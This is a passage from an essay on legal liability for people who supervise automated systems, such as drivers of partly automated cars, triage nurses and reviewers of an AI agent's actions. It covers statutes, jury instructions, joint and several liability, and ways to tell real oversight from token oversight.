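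Tesla and McGee would probably both have broken these rules in *Benavides*. Tesla let McGee keep using Autopilot despite his strikeouts, and McGee had plenty of time to see the junction. The rules wouldn't have cleared him, but the jury would have had a more definite question to answer about Tesla than whether its design was defective.

The statute protects supervisors most directly during takeovers. It bars juries from assigning the driver any fault for part of the time after the car hands over control. A firm rule might be necessary because jurors, like the people who judged Robyn's crash, may otherwise make little allowance for a driver who was less able to respond. Britain's user-in-charge has a similar immunity, but only from prosecution.

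The right length for the protected period is hard to determine. In their Jurist commentary *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023), Widen and Koopman doubt that the ten seconds allowed by a United Nations standard for automated lane-keeping is always enough, since a car might hand over control too late for anyone to recover. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* says that people can easily need tens of seconds to respond to a complex situation that requires thought. Even in the study of Level 3 driving, ten seconds would have been too short for the slowest driver.

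Any fixed period will excuse some drivers who saw the danger immediately and did nothing, and expose to liability some who needed longer. The risk to slower drivers is less serious if the end of the period only allows the jury to consider whether the driver was at fault, without presuming it. But the period doesn't help a driver whose car gives no warning, because it starts only when the car makes a request to take over. The jury would then have to decide what the driver should have noticed.

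Drivers would also need protection from criminal charges. A manufacturer can't change the criminal law by writing in the manual that the driver may read a book, so an American court could still convict a Level 3 driver who did so. Widen and Koopman want state legislatures to decide whether the driver can face charges and, if not, whether the manufacturer should.

### Making the organisation answer for its supervisors

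Unlike a driver, who chooses when to drive, a nurse doesn't decide how many patients to check or what the screen shows. Several scholars would therefore regulate the organisations that make those decisions.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without deciding what the person is for. It lists nine possible roles. Some improve performance, such as correcting errors or taking over in an emergency. In others, the person is there to slow the process down, to show respect for those affected or to preserve a job. A person can also bear legal and moral responsibility without being able to affect the outcome. The paper calls this person a "liability sponge", a term it takes from Elish and Hwang.

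Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state the supervisor's role, or to make companies state it and perhaps fine those that refuse, because the role determines what the supervisor needs. A nurse who is there to correct errors must be able to change a ranking, while one who explains rankings to patients only needs to understand them. A "liability sponge", who is there only to take the blame, needs no powers. Crootof and colleagues accept that it can be fair to hold supervisors responsible if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision.

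Another proposal is to regulate people and machines together as one system, as some American safety agencies already do. Under federal railway rules, designers of certain train control systems must keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time and give adequate warning before the operator has to act. The rules also limit displays to seven colours. Companies must record their assumptions about human performance so that they can later check them against experience.

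Such rules might have prevented the August 2017 collision of the USS *John McCain*, an American destroyer, in which ten sailors died. The ship's new navigation system kept making errors, so the captain used it in manual mode, without knowing that this removed several safeguards. Two helmsmen then lost track of which station controlled the steering, because the notice on the screen was too small. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the system.

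*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 policies and concludes that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them. American judges, for example, often overrule software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, and tend to do so in harmful ways, such as treating Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining an algorithm's recommendation can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

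Green also argues that these policies protect the people who choose the algorithm. If a human check seems to make a bad system safe, an agency can adopt the system and blame the checker when the system fails. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man over a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies behind the system also blamed its users. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green agrees that the officers could have investigated more carefully, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible.

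Green would require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that people can oversee it. Researchers would test the oversight on ordinary people in a laboratory and then on the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, and the agency would keep tracking how often staff overrode the algorithm. Green doesn't say who should pay damages, but in a lawsuit the tests would help show whether the agency could reasonably rely on its staff.

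This evidence doesn't show that supervision is useless. Much of it comes from tasks such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, where a person may know little that the software doesn't. Green acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors. Even an unreliable supervisor can be worth having if each software error does a lot of damage.

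### Why a firm might not pay for a second supervisor

Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000 actions in a shift, and ten of them would each cause $10,000 of harm if nobody stopped them. One supervisor catches five of these. Adding a second supervisor costs $400 and raises the number caught to eight.

| Supervisors | Harmful actions caught | Remaining harm | Cost of the second supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
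| None | 0 | $100,000 | – |
| One | 5 | $50,000 | – |
| Two | 8 | $20,000 | $400 |

The second supervisor costs $400 and prevents $30,000 of harm, so society gains from the hire, and so does a firm that has to pay for the harm. But a firm that can leave the loss with its first supervisor saves nothing by hiring a second, so it has no reason to spend the $400.

A firm can have reason to hire a second supervisor even if it bears only a small share of the loss. The supervisor would prevent $30,000 of harm at a cost of $400, so hiring saves the firm money if it pays more than about 1.3% of any harm. The required share rises as harms get smaller. If each harmful action cost $200 instead of $10,000, the supervisor would prevent only $600 of harm, and the firm would have to pay more than two-thirds of it for hiring to make sense.

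These figures leave out harmless actions that the second supervisor blocks by mistake. If each mistake cost $500, it would take about 60 per shift to cancel out the benefit. Green's evidence about harmful overrides is a good reason to measure how often these mistakes happen.

Supervisors who had to bear such large losses could pass the cost to the firm by demanding higher wages, but only if they knew how many errors they were likely to miss. People who miss errors usually don't know it. Supervisors would also need to be able to pay for the harm. Someone who earns $400 a shift can't cover $50,000 of harm, so most of the loss would stay with the victims.

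Vicarious liability already stops many employers from leaving the loss with a careless employee. A company can more easily leave it with a supervisor who is an independent contractor or a customer, as the driver of a partly automated car usually is. Employers also can't take on an employee's criminal punishment, as Uber couldn't with Vasquez's probation.

Companies can also push losses onto each other. *Humans Outside the Loop* describes how liability-limiting contract terms distance the makers of AI products from the harm those products cause, and proposes moving liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it. In the triage case, liability would have to move to the developer as well as the hospital. If only the hospital paid, it would have a good reason to hire more nurses, but the developer would have little reason to put blood pressure on the screen.

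### A supervisor with nothing to lose

If the firm pays for all the harm and the supervisor pays for none of it, the supervisor may stop watching. In the example, that would raise the harm from $50,000 to $100,000 a shift. The firm would want to prevent this but would struggle to notice it, because 990 of the 1,000 actions are harmless, and on those a supervisor who approves everything without looking gets the same results as one who checks carefully.

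This is a good argument for keeping some personal liability. The threat of liability might deter a safety driver from streaming a television programme at work, but it can do much less about limits on attention, such as the decline Anthropic measured over a session.

Liability can also lead supervisors to defer to a machine even when it may be wrong. Crootof and colleagues describe software that scores how risky it is to prescribe opioids to a patient. The company behind it says the score isn't meant to replace a doctor's judgement, but a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing. Researchers worry that the software wrongly flags cancer patients, among others. A doctor who fears prosecution will follow the score anyway, so the human check will achieve very little.

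A compromise is to make supervisors liable only for serious failures. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, are wary of holding the human liable when a system fails, unless someone can prove malice or serious negligence. Even then, they think designers remain responsible for building in safeguards against bad supervisors. Under such a rule, a supervisor who watched television all shift could be liable, but one who tried but caught only five of the ten harmful actions would not be. The firm could still retrain or dismiss a supervisor whose mistakes were less serious.

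### Sharing the loss among careless companies

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for those who carelessly deploy or use generative AI, when two or more of them unintentionally cause a harm that can't be divided between them. A company that deployed the AI system could then have to pay any share of the damages that jurors had shifted from the system to a user with no money. Nevada and Oregon usually make each careless defendant pay only its own share, but both already make exceptions for some kinds of pollution. The EU's new Product Liability Directive also lets a victim recover the whole loss from any one of several liable companies.

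Jurors might abuse joint and several liability by inventing a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. In the mock-jury experiment, learning about the rule raised the share of verdicts that put any fault on the company by an estimated 0.6 percentage points. The plausible range runs from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 8, so the experiment makes widespread abuse unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest amount.

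The rule could also leave a small firm with a huge bill for a small share of the fault, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that this might slow innovation. They think the stronger incentive to prevent harm is worth that risk.

The proposal creates a more serious problem for supervisors because it covers careless users as well as deployers. A supervisor who counted as a user could owe the entire sum if the company went bankrupt. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying the rule only to organisations. Even then, the rule would change who pays the victim but not how much fault the jury assigns to the supervisor, and a company that paid in full might try to recover part of the money from the supervisor.

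### Telling jurors about takeovers

Judges could instead give jurors a standard instruction on how hard it is to take over from a machine. In Avery's experiment, similar information removed the tendency to blame the human. An instruction would be cheap and would help supervisors who can't afford an expert witness.

But a general warning that takeovers are difficult might help a driver who had 11 seconds to react as much as one who had half a second. Avery didn't test the information in car crash cases, so we don't know whether jurors would distinguish between these drivers. Jurors may also give a judge's instruction more weight than a cross-examined expert's testimony, so a one-sided instruction could do more damage than a one-sided witness.

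It would be safer to have jurors first answer specific questions, such as when the warning came, what the supervisor could see and how long a careful person would have needed to react, and then divide the fault. A good jury instruction should reduce blame a lot for a driver who had half a second to react and very little for one who had 11 seconds.

### Telling token oversight from real oversight

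Most of these proposals depend on knowing what the supervisor could actually do. Chiodo and colleagues offer a way to describe part of this precisely. They treat the software as an "oracle machine", which in computer science means a program that can pause to put a question to an outside source, in this case a person. They call the question a "real query" if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. The person may also be able to halt the program, but they don't count a halt as a result. This gives three kinds of arrangement:

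| Arrangement | Real queries | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The nurse can only accept the software's rank or stop it |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end, and the answer is the output | The software suggests several ranks and the nurse picks one |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly without limit | The software asks about the pain, then about family history, and uses each answer to work out the rank |

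The classification can expose some kinds of token oversight. If the nurse's screen offers five ranks but the software ignores the nurse's choice, there is no real query. The classification also shows that compulsory approval can be a very limited power. A nurse who has to approve every rank is in the loop as Baum and Laux define it, but is doing only trivial monitoring if the only alternative is to stop the process.

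However, trivial monitoring can still save lives. Chiodo and colleagues put Uber's test car in this category, although that is debatable because Vasquez could steer as well as stop the car. The NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. An endpoint action can also be a rubber stamp. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, a person had a role at the end of the process, but the courts treated the decision as if the person had no real influence. The classification therefore describes what a supervisor's answer could change, but a court would still need to know whether the supervisor had the time and information to give a good one.

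Chiodo and colleagues generally prefer involved interaction, because each question reveals something about what the software is doing. But the more answers a person gives, the harder it is to tell which of them led to the harm. They call this trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it unavoidable. The company may be able to reduce it by keeping the exact version of the software and all its inputs, because investigators could then rerun the software with one answer changed.

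For harms that nobody can trace, they suggest learning from a 2006 decision by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. Several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer it causes. Nobody could prove whose asbestos had caused the disease, so the court made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma later that year and made each responsible employer liable for the full loss, so the same history also offers a precedent for joint and several liability.

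### Records, tests and the power to stop

Supervisors are much easier to judge fairly if the company logs what they saw and when. For the nurse, the log should record when the ranking appeared, whether the man's blood pressure was on the screen, and when the nurse approved the rank. Approval four seconds after the ranking appeared, with no blood pressure reading, would support the nurse's account, while approval after ten minutes with every reading visible would count against it.

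A log that records only a nurse's approval proves that the nurse signed off but doesn't show what information the nurse had. Even a log that also records the available readings can't prove that the nurse looked at them. Supervisors also need a right to see the log, since they may be in dispute with the company that keeps it.

Companies can measure how often a supervisor catches errors by inserting harmless test errors into ordinary work. A precise estimate takes many test errors. If a supervisor catches 5 of 10, the true rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 81%, while catching 50 of 100 would narrow the range to roughly 40% to 60%. The test errors should also be as hard to spot as real ones and appear throughout the shift, including near the end, when people are tired.

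A firm that tests its supervisors and finds that they catch few of the machine's errors creates evidence against itself, so it may prefer not to test them. Lawmakers could remove this incentive by requiring tests, or by letting courts presume that supervision was ineffective if the firm never tested it.

The test results could also set a limit on workload. A supervisor who has to check 1,000 actions in an eight-hour shift has less than 29 seconds for each. If tests show that a careful check takes two minutes, one person can check only 240 actions in that time. The company would then have to hire more people or send only the riskiest actions for review. If it did neither, the log and the test results would show that it had assigned more checks than the supervisor could do carefully.

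Supervisors need the authority to stop the system without asking permission, and some protection if a reasonable stop turns out to be unnecessary. A hospital that tells nurses to halt bad rankings but disciplines them for delays gives them conflicting instructions. If nurses who stopped the software in the past got into trouble for it, the hospital can't fairly argue that the next nurse was free to do the same.

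Stopping must also be safe. A car that halts in the fast lane, or triage software that shuts down and leaves a waiting room full of patients unranked, may do more harm than the original error. Crootof and colleagues therefore recommend designing machines to fail safely, and point out that when time to react is very short, it may be safer for the machine to handle the failure itself than to hand control to a person.
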